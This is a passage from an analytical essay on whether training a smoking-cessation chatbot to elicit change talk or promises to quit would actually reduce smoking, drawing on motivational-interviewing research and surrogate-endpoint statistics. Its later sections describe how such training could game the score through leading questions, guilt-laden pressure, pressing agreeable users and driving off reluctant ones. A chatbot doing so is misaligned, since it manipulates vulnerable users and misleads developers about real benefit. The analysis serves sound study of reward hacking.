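Sometimes the counselor supplies the statement and the client only agrees. In one of Gosens and colleagues' examples, the therapist sums up the client's view as "I want to stop completely. I want to stop smoking weed," and the client answers, "Yes." The coders recorded this as the client stating a desire to change. Amrhein and colleagues did not count bare agreement in their 2003 study, so they would have left this reply out.

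A rule that excludes "yes" removes only the simplest cases. In the schizophrenia study, one therapist asked, "You're sleeping well, aren't you, on these medications?" Another asked why the patient's doctor thought the medication was important. The patient said it was just for the illness, and the therapist replied, "Yes, for your illness. So it does help you." Dobber and colleagues judged change talk that therapists had drawn out artificially to be of poor quality, and found that it never seemed to start any further process of change. They based that judgment on their own reading of whole sessions, so a program that labels one utterance at a time would have little basis for making it.

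Coaches also drew out change talk far more often than researchers found signs that it mattered. In the smoking study, Dobber and colleagues identified 210 occasions when a coach tried to elicit change talk, and patients produced it on 198 of them. The researchers also looked for signs of a deeper process, such as a patient arguing themselves into quitting or becoming more confident about it, but linked only 16 such signs to those 210 occasions. The signs are open to interpretation, and the researchers stress that nobody can observe such processes directly. Still, a program that rewarded change talk would have recorded a success nearly every time a coach tried to elicit it.

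### Which techniques draw out which words

Earlier researchers grouped counselor behavior more broadly. In *Therapist influence on client language during motivational interviewing sessions*, Moyers and Martin (2006) studied 38 sessions from Project MATCH, a large American trial of alcohol treatments. Change talk (statements in favor of change) was more likely to follow behavior that fits MI, and resistance was more likely to follow behavior that MI discourages. In Gaume and colleagues' study of 97 emergency patients, change talk followed only MI-consistent behavior more often than chance, but sustain talk also followed that behavior more often than chance.

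To examine each technique separately, Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, coded nearly 30,000 utterances from counseling sessions about drinking with 92 students whose colleges had sent them. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows what percentage of the change and sustain talk directly following each technique was change talk.

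| Counselor's statement | Change talk follows | Sustain talk follows | Proportion of change talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 41% | 20% | 67% |
| Affirmation | 40% | 5% | 88% |
| Simple reflection (repeats or rephrases) | 37% | 16% | 70% |
| Complex reflection (adds meaning) | 37% | 16% | 69% |
| Closed question | 23% | 7% | 76% |
| Giving information | 15% | 6% | 72% |

Change talk followed about 30% of all counselor statements and sustain talk followed about 12%, so open questions and reflections drew out more of both. This coding system did not record whether a question or reflection invited talk for or against change, so "What worries you about your drinking?" and "What do you like about it?" were both coded as open questions. Counselors also asked students for the pros and cons of drinking as a planned exercise, so some of the sustain talk was an answer they had asked for.

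Apodaca and colleagues interpret their results in light of a 2014 study by Barnett and colleagues, which did record direction. Barnett and colleagues found that more change talk tended to follow reflections of change talk, and more sustain talk tended to follow reflections of sustain talk.

The scoring rule again affects which questions the reward favors. Counting change talk would favor open questions over closed ones (41% versus 23%), while using the proportion would favor closed questions because they draw out little sustain talk. Yet Apodaca and colleagues found that closed questions mostly led students away from the subject of changing their drinking. A chatbot could improve its proportion by asking "How many did you have yesterday?" without addressing the smoker's mixed feelings.

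Affirmations did well under both rules, but only 144 came directly before a student's statement. Apodaca and colleagues suggest that an affirmation almost always acknowledges something the client has said or done in favor of change. A smoker who hears "You got through a whole evening without one," for instance, might say more about that evening. This may explain why affirmations did so much better here than in the other studies, which grouped them with remarks such as requests for permission.

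Counselors may also influence whether clients commit to change or only give reasons for it. *Veterinary communication can influence farmer Change Talk* studied vets advising farmers on herd health. Farmers gave reasons for change more often than expected by chance after a vet's reflections, and made commitments more often than expected by chance after a separate group of remarks consistent with MI. If the same is true of smokers, a chatbot could raise a score based on commitments by changing its technique.

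### Whether counselors lead or follow

A weakness of all these studies is that counselors choose their replies partly in response to what the client has just said. A counselor usually has to hear change talk before reflecting it. A smoker who has begun listing reasons to quit might give the next reason whatever the counselor says.

Sequential analysis could make a counselor seem to influence a client even when the counselor has no effect. Suppose a smoker's statements are of the same kind as the previous one 70% of the time, whatever the counselor says. If the counselor reflects each statement back, sequential analysis would find change talk after 70% of the reflections toward quitting and sustain talk after 70% of those toward smoking. These figures resemble the real ones of 76% and 58%.

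Pooling patients adds to the problem. Dobber and colleagues pooled the statements from all 109 smoking sessions, 72 of them led by one coach. Patients who were eager to quit would have given their coaches more change talk to reflect and then produced more of it themselves. Reluctant patients would have done less of both. Pooling the two groups will make reflections toward quitting and change talk occur together even if the reflections have no effect.

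A better comparison would hold the client's previous statement constant. Researchers could take all the moments when a smoker had just given a reason to quit, and compare what the smoker said next when the counselor reflected that reason with what the smoker said when the counselor made a neutral remark. The percentages in the tables don't make this comparison, because they are based only on the counselor's statement and the one that followed it, not on what came before.

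Questions are less open to the objection, since a counselor can ask about a cough the client hasn't mentioned. Among the smokers, change talk followed 66% of questions toward quitting and 12% of questions toward smoking. Some of this gap may come from timing, because coaches can wait to ask about quitting until a smoker seems ready. But much of it must come from the questions themselves. Almost any smoker, even one who is going to quit tomorrow, will produce sustain talk when answering "What do you enjoy about smoking?" The question affects what the smoker talks about, but it may not affect their motivation.

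Influence in typed conversation seems to run in both directions. Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, studied about 81,000 text-message conversations between 408 volunteer or staff counselors and people in crisis. They measured how far each side took up the other's language:

C = P(the reply contains a given kind of word, if the previous message did) − P(the reply contains it)

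For small words that people choose without much thought, such as articles and prepositions, counselors followed texters more than texters followed counselors (0.030 compared with 0.019). But texters were also about 4–5% more likely to use words about the future, other people or positive feelings when the counselor's last message had contained such words.

This effect is much smaller than those in the MI studies, partly because it comes from single words rather than direct questions. It has the same weakness, because both people may be responding to something the texter said earlier. But it comes from ordinary typed messages, the kind a chatbot's users write.

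Althoff and colleagues noticed another influence, unrelated to the counselor's technique. Texters' language became sharply more positive at the end of the conversation, whether or not they later said they felt better. The researchers attribute this to politeness, since people thank a counselor for listening even when they feel no better. A rule that scores only the last thing a smoker says would be especially affected by this politeness.

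### Experiments on talk

To find out whether a counselor's replies shape what a client says, researchers have to decide in advance what the counselor will do. Psychologists first did this with much simpler material than counseling. In 1955, Joel Greenspoon asked students to say any single words that came to mind. When he murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun, they produced more plural nouns, and when he murmured "huh-uh," they produced fewer. Psychologists called this verbal conditioning. They later argued about whether people responded without noticing or had worked out what the experimenter wanted and gone along with it, either of which would be a problem for a reward based on what users say.

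In 1966, Charles Truax looked for the same process in recordings of one client's psychotherapy with Carl Rogers, whose client-centered approach MI builds on. Rogers held that a therapist should accept whatever a client says without conditions. Truax found that Rogers responded with more warmth and empathy to some kinds of statement than to others, and that most of the kinds he favored became more common during treatment. Truax studied only one client and didn't control what Rogers did, so the client might have changed in the same way anyway. But the study suggests that even a therapist who tries not to steer a client may do so.

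Glynn and Moyers (2010), in *Chasing change talk*, ran an experiment with MI in which nine graduate students in clinical psychology counseled 47 undergraduates who were concerned about their drinking. In each session, the counselor alternated between two styles every 12 minutes, in the order ABAB. In one style, the counselor tried to evoke change talk and responded to it when it came. The other style was functional analysis, a standard technique for working out what leads to a person's drinking and what follows from it. During functional analysis, the counselor gave change talk no special response.

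The students' proportion of change talk was 1.19 standard deviations higher when counselors were trying to evoke it than when they used functional analysis. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score in the evoking style would be higher than about 88% of the scores in functional analysis. The difference can't be explained by students' talk prompting counselors to switch styles, because the study design determined when they switched. Differences between students can't explain it either, since every student experienced both styles.

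The size of the effect depends on the comparison. A counselor doing functional analysis asks what happens before and after drinking, and the answers often include what the student likes about it. Part of the gap may therefore come from sustain talk that functional analysis prompted, rather than from change talk that the other style produced. Because each student experienced both styles in one session, the experiment couldn't have linked either style to how much the student drank later.

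In Project ELICIT, a larger trial, CASAA planned to train 140 clinicians. All of them would receive the customary training, which concentrated on empathic listening and the spirit of MI. Some would be randomly assigned to receive further training in drawing out and selectively reinforcing change talk. The researchers would then code sessions between the clinicians and their own clients at several points after the training.

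In 2017, Theresa Moyers and colleagues reported that clients of the clinicians with the extra training voiced less sustain talk, but not more change talk. So the clinicians had influenced what clients said, though not in the main way intended. One possible reason is that the comparison group had also learned MI, and good listening may already draw out most of clients' change talk. It may also be easier for a counselor to stop asking what clients enjoy about a habit than to find new reasons for giving it up.

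The result also makes a score harder to interpret. As with Dana, the proportion of change talk rises when sustain talk falls, even if the client says no more in favor of change than before. Sustain talk might have fallen because clients felt less attached to the habit, or only because counselors gave them fewer chances to express that attachment. The trial could not distinguish these explanations, because the researchers evaluated the training by coding sessions and did not follow up on clients' drug use.

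### The same smoker with two counselors

We can use the percentages from the smoking study to estimate how much a counselor could change a score. Suppose a smoker talks to two counselors, Ruth and Tom, on separate occasions, with the same mixed feelings each time. Each counselor makes 40 statements. Ruth mostly asks about and reflects the case for quitting, while Tom gives equal time to both sides.

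| Counselor's statement | Ruth | Tom | Change talk follows | Sustain talk follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection toward quitting | 15 | 8 | 76% | 5% |
| Question toward quitting | 9 | 7 | 66% | 5% |
| Reflection toward smoking | 3 | 8 | 16% | 58% |
| Question toward smoking | 3 | 7 | 12% | 58% |
| Other remarks, such as information | 10 | 10 | 16% | 6% |

Counting only the smoker's first statement after each of Ruth's, the expected number of change-talk statements is

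(15 × 0.76) + (9 × 0.66) + (3 × 0.16) + (3 × 0.12) + (10 × 0.16) = 19.8

The same calculation for Tom gives 14.4 change-talk statements. The expected number of sustain-talk statements is 5.3 with Ruth and about 10 with Tom. The smoker's proportion of change talk is therefore 79% with Ruth and 59% with Tom. Under Galland and colleagues' rule of 5 points for change talk and -5 for sustain talk, Ruth would earn about 73 points and Tom about 22.

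Neither counselor is an extreme case. The coaches in the smoking study made about two prompts toward quitting for every one toward smoking, a ratio between Ruth's four to one and Tom's one to one. The 20-point gap is large compared with the differences researchers hope to detect between clients. In Yokotani's study, gamblers who had abstained for three years differed from the others by only six points, although they were writing posts rather than answering a counselor.

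The calculation assumes that the counselor's statements caused all of the difference in the percentages, which they probably didn't. If half of the gap between each percentage and the overall average came from the smoker's own train of thought, Ruth would get only 2.7 more change-talk statements than Tom, and the proportions would be 76% and 64%. That 12-point difference is still twice the one between Yokotani's two groups.

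Chatbots, like human counselors, can differ in how often they ask for change talk. The AI counselor in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* frequently asked questions designed to elicit it. If its users produce more change talk than another chatbot's users, some of the difference may come from how often it asks.

Glynn and Moyers' experiment allows a rough estimate of the counselor's influence that doesn't depend on whether counselors were following clients or clients were following counselors. With equal time in each style, a difference of 1.19 standard deviations means that the counselor's style accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the proportion of change talk. By comparison, that proportion's correlation of 0.16 with clients' later behavior means that it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in that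 behavior. Ordinary counselors probably differ less than two styles chosen for their contrast, so the counselor would usually account for less of the variation in the score. But a chatbot in training can try styles that differ at least as much, and training can most easily raise the part of the score that depends on the chatbot's own replies.

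## Whether raising the words raises the behavior

A chatbot that learns to draw out more promises to quit helps smokers only if more of them quit as a result. Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades, because they often want to judge a treatment by a surrogate outcome, such as a blood test, instead of waiting years to see whether patients live longer.

### Treatments that improve the surrogate outcome

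People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die than other heart attack patients, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Researchers then compared the drugs with a placebo in a large trial, only in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), and 22 of 725 taking a placebo died (3.0%).

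Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate outcome, and people with better surrogate outcomes generally do better, but the treatment still does harm.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion for calling an early measure a surrogate. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate outcome, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the true outcome. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate outcome and B for the outcome that matters, this means

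P(B | S, Z) = P(B | S)

In the smoking example, a promise to quit would have to be equally good evidence of quitting no matter which chatbot the smoker talked to. Suppose 100 smokers talk to a chatbot that asks open questions, and 100 similar smokers talk to one that asks directly for a promise. Suppose also that the second chatbot gets twice as many promises, but the people who make the extra promises quit no more often than smokers who promise nothing.

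| | Chatbot that asks open questions | Chatbot that asks for a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who promise to quit | 30 | 60 |
| Quit among those who promise | 12 of 30 (40%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Quit among those who don't | 7 of 70 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Total who quit | 19 | 19 |

If Prentice's criterion had held, 40% of the 60 promisers would have quit, and the total would have risen from 19 to 28. Yet with either chatbot, smokers who promise to quit are much more likely to do so than smokers who don't. A developer who followed up the users of only one chatbot would therefore find that promises predict quitting and would not discover that the criterion fails.

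*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with higher surrogate outcomes must do at least as well as people with lower ones. The treatment must not make high surrogate outcomes less common, at any cutoff for "high." Among people with the same surrogate outcome, the treated must do at least as well as the untreated. The chatbot that asks for promises fails the last condition, because only 25% of the people who made it a promise quit, compared with 40% for the other chatbot. It does no harm in this example, but the rise in promises doesn't guarantee that.

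A treatment can improve a surrogate outcome and still do harm through a separate effect. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a treatment that helps patients by improving the surrogate outcome but can also cause lethal side effects. If the risk of those side effects grows in proportion to the benefit, patients may not live any longer even though the surrogate outcome improves. Something similar could happen if a chatbot made smokers feel guilty, and the guilt made them promise more firmly to quit but also want a cigarette more.

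### A score with two sources

A simple model shows why recordings of ordinary counseling sessions can't settle whether raising the score would help. Let S be a smoker's commitment score. Part of it, C, is commitment that the smoker would have voiced to any counselor. The rest, E, is extra wording that this particular counselor drew out:

S = C + E

Let B be how many fewer cigarettes a day the person smokes a month later:

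B = bC + cE

Here b is the reduction in smoking that goes with each point of the smoker's own commitment, and c is the reduction that each point of prompted wording produces. Suppose b is 2 and c is 0, so the prompted wording has no effect on smoking. Four invented smokers talk to two chatbots, one of which prompts its users for commitments and adds 2 points to their scores.

| Smoker | Chatbot | Own commitment (C) | Drawn-out wording (E) | Score (S) | Fewer cigarettes a day (B) |
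|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Plain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Joel | Plain | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Kemal | Prompting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Lena | Prompting | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

The smokers with higher scores tend to cut down more, by an average of one cigarette a day for each extra point, and the correlation between S and B is 0.71. But if training raised E by 2 for all four smokers, their average score would rise from 3 to 5 and their average reduction would stay at four cigarettes a day. A developer who used the correlation to predict that adding 2 points to everyone's score would cut each person's smoking by another two cigarettes a day would therefore be wrong.

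When C and E are unrelated, as they are here, the relationship between score and behavior in the recordings is

slope = (b × Var(C) + c × Var(E)) / (Var(C) + Var(E))

Var is the variance, which measures how much a quantity differs between conversations. The slope is a weighted average of b and c, but the benefit of adding a point to E depends only on c. Glynn and Moyers' experiment suggested that the counselor's style could account for about a quarter of the variation in the proportion of change talk. If the same were true of this score, the slope would be 0.75b + 0.25c. A slope estimated from recordings would then mostly reflect the effect of clients' own commitment, but the benefit of training would depend on the effect of the words the chatbot adds.

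The extra words could also increase smoking. If c were −1, perhaps because smokers resented the prompting, the slope for these four people would still be positive, at 0.5, so the score would still predict cutting down. But training that added 2 points to E would leave everyone smoking two more cigarettes a day than they otherwise would. If c were as large as b, words drawn out by prompting would be worth as much as spontaneous ones, and rewarding them would reduce smoking.

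Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, measure how much a treatment's effect on the surrogate outcome helps in estimating its effect on the true outcome. Let ΔS be the effect on one person's surrogate outcome, ΔB the effect on the same person's true outcome, and β the weight that converts one into the other. The usefulness of the surrogate outcome is

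R = average of ΔB² − average of (ΔB − βΔS)²

R is positive if the converted surrogate effect gives a better estimate than assuming no effect, and negative if it gives a worse one. When c is 0, switching a smoker to the prompting chatbot changes the score by 2 and smoking by 0. A weight of 1 then gives R = 0 − 4 = −4. The best weight is 0, which means ignoring the score.

Nobody can observe ΔS or ΔB, because the same smoker can't have the same evening with both chatbots. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the weight that performs best in the worst case they allow. In their simulations, this weight shrank toward zero when the data didn't rule out surrogate and true effects in opposite directions. They tried the method on kidney disease trials, using the change in kidney function after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years. Those two measurements of the same organ are much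 more closely related than a promise to quit and a month without cigarettes.

### The trial behind the 2003 study

The sessions in which Amrhein and colleagues found that commitment strength predicted abstinence came from a randomized trial that tested whether the sessions themselves helped. Miller, Yahne and Tonigan (2003), in *Motivational interviewing in drug abuse services*, studied 208 people entering public treatment programs for drug problems, 152 of them outpatients and 56 inpatients. They randomly assigned some to a single MI session and the others to none. For a year they tracked drug use through self-reports, urine tests and reports from people close to the patients. Abstinence increased substantially in both groups, but the MI session made no difference.

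What patients said in the session therefore predicted their drug use, even though having the session did not change it. Both results fit the model if the session mostly gave patients a chance to voice commitment they already had. Similar patients in the other group would have had the same commitment, but nobody recorded them expressing it. Most clients in Amrhein's study had good outcomes, but patients without a session did about as well overall.

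The lack of an effect was a surprise. Miller and Rose report that in three earlier trials, people who had one motivational interviewing (MI) session at the start of substance abuse treatment were twice as likely to be completely abstinent three to six months later.

Miller and Rose blame the manual that therapists had to follow, which Miller had written. It required them to begin with open-ended MI, present the client's assessment results, return to MI and finish by asking for commitment to a plan. Clients who later did well became steadily more committed to abstinence during the session. Among those who did badly, commitment rose at first, then fell while the therapist presented the assessment. It climbed steeply when the therapist returned to MI, but dropped to zero in the last tenth of the session, when the therapist asked for a plan. Miller and Rose think the therapists pushed ahead before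 these clients were ready, and so lost the motivation they had built up.

Miller and Rose's explanation may be right. The clients who did well and those who did badly had not differed significantly at the start in drug use or on measures of motivation. Sessions that helped some clients and harmed others could also produce an average effect of zero. But Miller and Rose proposed the explanation after seeing the results. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* notes that nobody had predicted which kind of talk would matter, or at which point in the session. The request for a plan might also have revealed a reluctance that the measures of motivation had missed.

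If so, asking for a plan was useful because it separated the clients who would later do badly from the rest. Just before they were asked, the clients who would do badly were sounding increasingly committed to giving up drugs. A chatbot rewarded for how committed its user last sounded could earn a higher score by ending the conversation before asking for a plan.

### Tests of the whole chain

Researchers often use mediation analysis to test whether counselors change clients' behavior by changing what clients say. They estimate how much more change talk clients voice for each additional counselor action that fits MI. They then estimate how much behavior changes for each additional statement of change talk among clients whose counselors acted alike. Multiplying the two estimates gives the mediated effect, which is the amount of behavior change that appears to happen through talk.

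Moyers, Martin and colleagues (2007) tested the links separately in *Client language as a mediator of motivational interviewing efficacy*. In 38 Project MATCH sessions, change talk tended to follow MI-consistent behavior. In another 45 sessions from the same trial, clients' change talk predicted their drinking, even after the researchers accounted for how severe their problems had been. Moyers and colleagues describe this as preliminary support for the chain. But in the model, the 38 sessions show that counselors can produce E, and the 45 show that S predicts B. Both would be true of the four invented smokers, even though the wording their counselor elicits doesn't help them.

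In a 2012 study of young men's drinking, Gaume and colleagues used the same sessions to test whether counselor skills predicted change talk and whether change talk predicted drinking. Total change talk did not predict drinking. One kind of talk did, but none of the counselor skills they tested predicted it. The skills also had no direct link to drinking. The working alliance, meaning how well counselor and client worked together, predicted change talk more strongly than the skills did.

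Pirlott, Kisbu-Sakarya and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanisms of motivational interviewing in health promotion*, found support for the full chain from counselor remarks to change talk to behavior, in a program that encouraged firefighters to eat more fruit and vegetables. Firefighters whose counselors made more remarks consistent with motivational interviewing voiced more change talk (a correlation of 0.61), and those who voiced more increased their intake more over the following year (0.33). The estimated effect through change talk was 0.06 servings a day for each additional counselor remark, or about 1.4 servings a day for a counselor who made 23 more such remarks than average (one standard deviation).

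But the number of these counselor remarks correlated at only 0.05 with the increase in the firefighters' intake. Counselors who did more MI drew out more change talk, but their clients did not eat noticeably more fruit and vegetables. The overall correlation matters more than the mediated effect for a developer who can change only the counselor's side of the conversation.

The four smokers show how a mediated effect can appear even when the prompted words do nothing. The prompting chatbot raises scores by 2 points. Among the users of either chatbot, each extra point goes with two fewer cigarettes a day, because the two people differ only in their own commitment. Multiplying these figures gives a mediated effect of four fewer cigarettes a day. But both chatbots' users cut down by the same average amount, so the analysis also assigns the prompting chatbot a separate harmful effect of four more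 cigarettes a day, which cancels the supposed benefit. Both effects are artifacts of differences between the smokers.

Randomly assigning clients to counselors doesn't determine which clients make promises, so motivation could still explain both the promises and the behavior change. Researchers can adjust for clients' motivation at the start, but they will mistake the effects of any motivation they fail to measure for effects of what clients said.

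The firefighters who increased their intake and those who didn't had reported similar intentions and motivation beforehand, which makes prior motivation a less likely explanation. But the results are hard to generalize for other reasons. Pirlott and colleagues chose 43 of the 202 firefighters who had received MI, 21 of whom had increased their intake by at least half and 22 of whom had changed it by less than 15%. Comparing such distinct groups makes a correlation look stronger than it would among all 202. The firefighters who improved had also started with fewer servings a day (3.5 compared with 4.9), leaving them more room to improve, and all the figures were self-reported.

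### Experiments that change the counseling

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by assigning people to different styles of counseling and comparing what they later do. Miller and Rose describe a 1993 experiment in which the same counselors gave clients feedback on their drinking in one of two styles, chosen at random. They either argued for change and confronted resistance, or used MI. Clients who received MI voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance. But the amount of change talk had no significant relationship to later drinking, while clients who resisted more drank more up to two years later.

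Other experimenters have tried to isolate the part of MI that deliberately draws out change talk. In a 2001 trial by Sellman and colleagues, people with moderately severe drinking problems received either nondirective counseling, a single feedback session or motivational enhancement therapy, which combines MI with feedback from an assessment. Those in motivational enhancement therapy reduced their heavy drinking more than the other two groups did. Miller and Rose take this as evidence that MI's techniques have a large effect. But the therapy differed from nondirective counseling by including feedback as well as by seeking more change talk.

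*Dismantling motivational interviewing* (Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 139 problem drinkers seeking treatment to full motivational interviewing (MI), MI without its directional element, or no therapy. In the second group, counselors kept MI's empathic and collaborative style but did not steer clients toward change talk. By the eighth week, all three groups had reduced their drinking by about the same amount. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce alcohol use*, an earlier study by the same team had also found no benefit of MI over no therapy.

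This is evidence against the idea that drawing out change talk makes people drink less, but it isn't conclusive. With 139 people in three groups, the researchers could easily have missed a small benefit. Full MI may also have produced little more change talk than the other version, as happened with the extra clinician training that Moyers and colleagues evaluated in 2017. To test the reward directly, an experiment would have to produce a clear difference in talk and then measure behavior. The 1993 experiment produced such a difference, but counselors also argued and confronted more in one style than in the other, so a difference in drinking would not have shown that talk caused it.

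### Experiments outside counseling

In 1968, the psychologists Todd Risley and Betty Hart tested the connection between words and deeds more directly, in a simpler setting. They rewarded preschool children for reporting what they had played with. When the children were rewarded for saying they had used a particular material, whether or not they had, they said so more often but did not use it more. When only true reports earned the reward, they began to use the material more. After Risley and Hart had repeated both steps with several materials, rewarding the reports, whether or not they were true, was enough to change what the children did.

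Training a chatbot on promises resembles the stage of the experiment when the experimenters rewarded the children's reports without checking them. The children eventually made their actions match their words, but only after a period in which the reward depended on their actions. The two cases also differ in important ways. The children were describing something they had already done, which an adult could check, and they received the rewards themselves. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the chatbot, while the smoker gets nothing for making the promise or keeping it.

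A smoker's promise expresses something closer to an intention. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experimental tests of interventions that had strengthened people's intentions relative to a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.36. If the behavior follows a bell curve, the average person who received an intervention did better than about 64% of the control group. Interventions that strengthen intentions can therefore also change behavior.

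These results don't give a value for c. The interventions often included information, persuasion or practice, which could have changed behavior without changing intentions. Participants also reported their intentions on questionnaires, and nobody rewarded the experimenters for firmer answers. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions had less effect on behavior when people had less control over the behavior, when others might react to it and when circumstances encouraged habits. All three conditions apply to smoking, which is addictive, often social and closely tied to routines such as morning coffee.

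Asking people whether they intend to do something can make them slightly more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behavior effect. In 2016, Wood, Conner and colleagues combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. In a 2015 review limited to health behaviors, Rodrigues, O'Brien and colleagues found an average of 0.09. If 10 out of 100 smokers would quit without being asked, the smaller effect would raise the number to about 12 and the larger to about 15.

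That would be a worthwhile benefit from a single question. But the experiments compare everyone the researchers asked, whatever their answer, with people they didn't ask. The benefit is therefore a reason for the chatbot to ask the question. It doesn't show that wording the question to get more people to say yes would lead more of them to quit.

Plans have stronger experimental support. Miller and Rose compare commitment language to what the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls implementation intentions, which specify when and where a person will act, such as "If I want a cigarette after dinner, I'll go for a walk." In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on whether people reached their goals.

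The value of eliciting a statement from a user probably depends on what the user says. Working out a plan for the hour after dinner gives a smoker something to do when the craving comes, whereas saying "I swear I'm done" does not. But coders would rate the oath high for strength, and both statements would score +2 on Ali's scale if coders classed both as commitments. Training a chatbot on either score would therefore not teach it to elicit plans rather than oaths.

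### Self-persuasion and pressure

If talking does help cause change, cognitive dissonance is one likely reason. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on tedious tasks and then paid some of them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students paid $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was enough to justify the lie, while students paid only $1 lacked that justification and eased their discomfort by changing their opinion.

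Bem explained the result without assuming that the students felt any discomfort. An observer who hears someone paid $20 to praise a task will attribute the praise to the money, but will take the praise more seriously if the payment was $1. Bem thought the students judged their own words in much the same way.

In both theories, people persuade themselves when they can't easily attribute their words to something else. A smoker who says "I'll throw the pack out tonight" after the chatbot's third request has an obvious outside reason for saying it, unlike one who says it without prompting. If this is right, c would be higher when a reply leaves the smoker free to say something else and lower when a reply makes the promise hard to avoid. Replies that make promises hard to avoid may also be the most efficient way to raise the score.

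Some MI evidence fits poorly with the idea that making a firm promise is enough to change someone. Miller and Rose report that in the 2003 study, how committed clients sounded at the start of the session did not predict whether they changed, but growth in their commitment to abstinence during the session did. Those who changed most had started out strongly committed to continuing to use drugs. If hearing oneself promise were enough, promises at the start should have helped too. Miller and Rose suspect that people often decide to change without saying so, in which case a score based on talk would miss them.

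Commitment language also predicted outcomes in a 2008 study by Aharonovich and colleagues of cognitive-behavioral therapy for cocaine dependence, where drawing out change talk is not the central method. Patients whose average commitment was stronger provided more drug-free urine samples. This result fits the view that the words were a sign of motivation patients already had. But patients in any therapy can hear themselves speak, so it doesn't rule out self-persuasion.

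A good counselor may cause both the talk and the change. Before the first description of MI, Miller trained nine counselors in behavior therapy for problem drinkers, and three supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed. The rankings accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later. Nine counselors are too few for a reliable estimate, and Magill and colleagues later found almost no relationship between empathy and outcomes. But if empathy does help, a chatbot that became more empathic might get more promises and help more people quit, even if the promises had no effect.

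A chatbot could also get more promises through pressure. Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that many MI researchers draw on, distinguishes wanting to do something for one's own reasons from doing it because of outside pressure or guilt. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* gives the example of a counselor who tells a client that the decision to leave treatment is theirs, but adds that many who leave fail on their own. The client may then feel pressured to stay.

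A chatbot might tell a smoker, "It's up to you, but most people who put this off never quit," and the smoker might answer, "Okay, I'll quit tonight." Pirlott and colleagues note that a person's own motivation produces more lasting change than motivation from outside. The smoker might throw out the pack that night and buy another once the pressure has worn off. A reward computed from the answer would be the same whether or not the smoker relapsed.

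## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

Training a chatbot on promises is a search for replies that people answer with promises. As before, x is the conversation so far, y the chatbot's reply and o the user's next message, and s(o) is the score of that message. Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = average of s(o), with y drawn from π(y | x) and o drawn from P(o | x, y)

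P(o | x, y) is the probability that the user writes o after reading y, the chatbot's reply. Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, the reply therefore helps determine the message used to score it.

Suppose the score is the share of answers that contain a promise to quit. The table uses invented figures for 100 smokers to show four ways training could raise the score from 30% to 40%.

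| What happens | Smokers who answer | Smokers who promise | Score | Smokers who quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 30 | 30% | 20 |
| Better listening helps more people decide to quit | 100 | 40 | 40% | 25 |
| Leading questions get promises from undecided people | 100 | 40 | 40% | 20 |
| The chatbot finds the users who agree to almost anything and presses them | 100 | 40 | 40% | 20 |
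| Blunt replies drive away 25 reluctant users | 75 | 30 | 40% | 18 |

The developer sees the same improvement in every case. When reluctant users leave, the score rises because people who would have refused are no longer counted, even though no more users have made a promise. Counting everyone who leaves as a failure would remove that gain, but it would also penalize the chatbot for smokers who close the app and quit smoking.

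### Choosing the best of several replies

In many training methods, the chatbot drafts several replies, a program predicts how each would score, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the one with the highest predicted score. Suppose the smoker writes, "I want to quit, but this is a terrible week," and the chatbot drafts four replies (the probabilities are invented).

| Draft reply | Predicted chance of a promise |
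|---|---|
| "You could carry on until things calm down." | 5% |
| "What would a better week look like?" | 20% |
| "It's a hard week, and quitting still matters to you." | 30% |
| "Promise me you'll throw the pack out tonight?" | 60% |

The program would choose the demand for a promise, and would do so more often when it has more drafts to choose from. If one draft in five is such a demand, and demands always score highest, the program will choose a demand 59% of the time with four drafts (1 − 0.8⁴) and 97% of the time with 16.

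Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule. Let g be 1 if a reply has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of the model's replies that score no higher than this one. Choosing the best of N drafts changes the frequency of the trait by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when replies with the trait tend to rank near the top. In the example, demands rise from 20% to 59% of replies, a change of 39 percentage points.

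Training that adjusts probabilities directly has a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyze the ideal result of raising a reward r while staying close to the starting model π₀:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(k × r(x, y))

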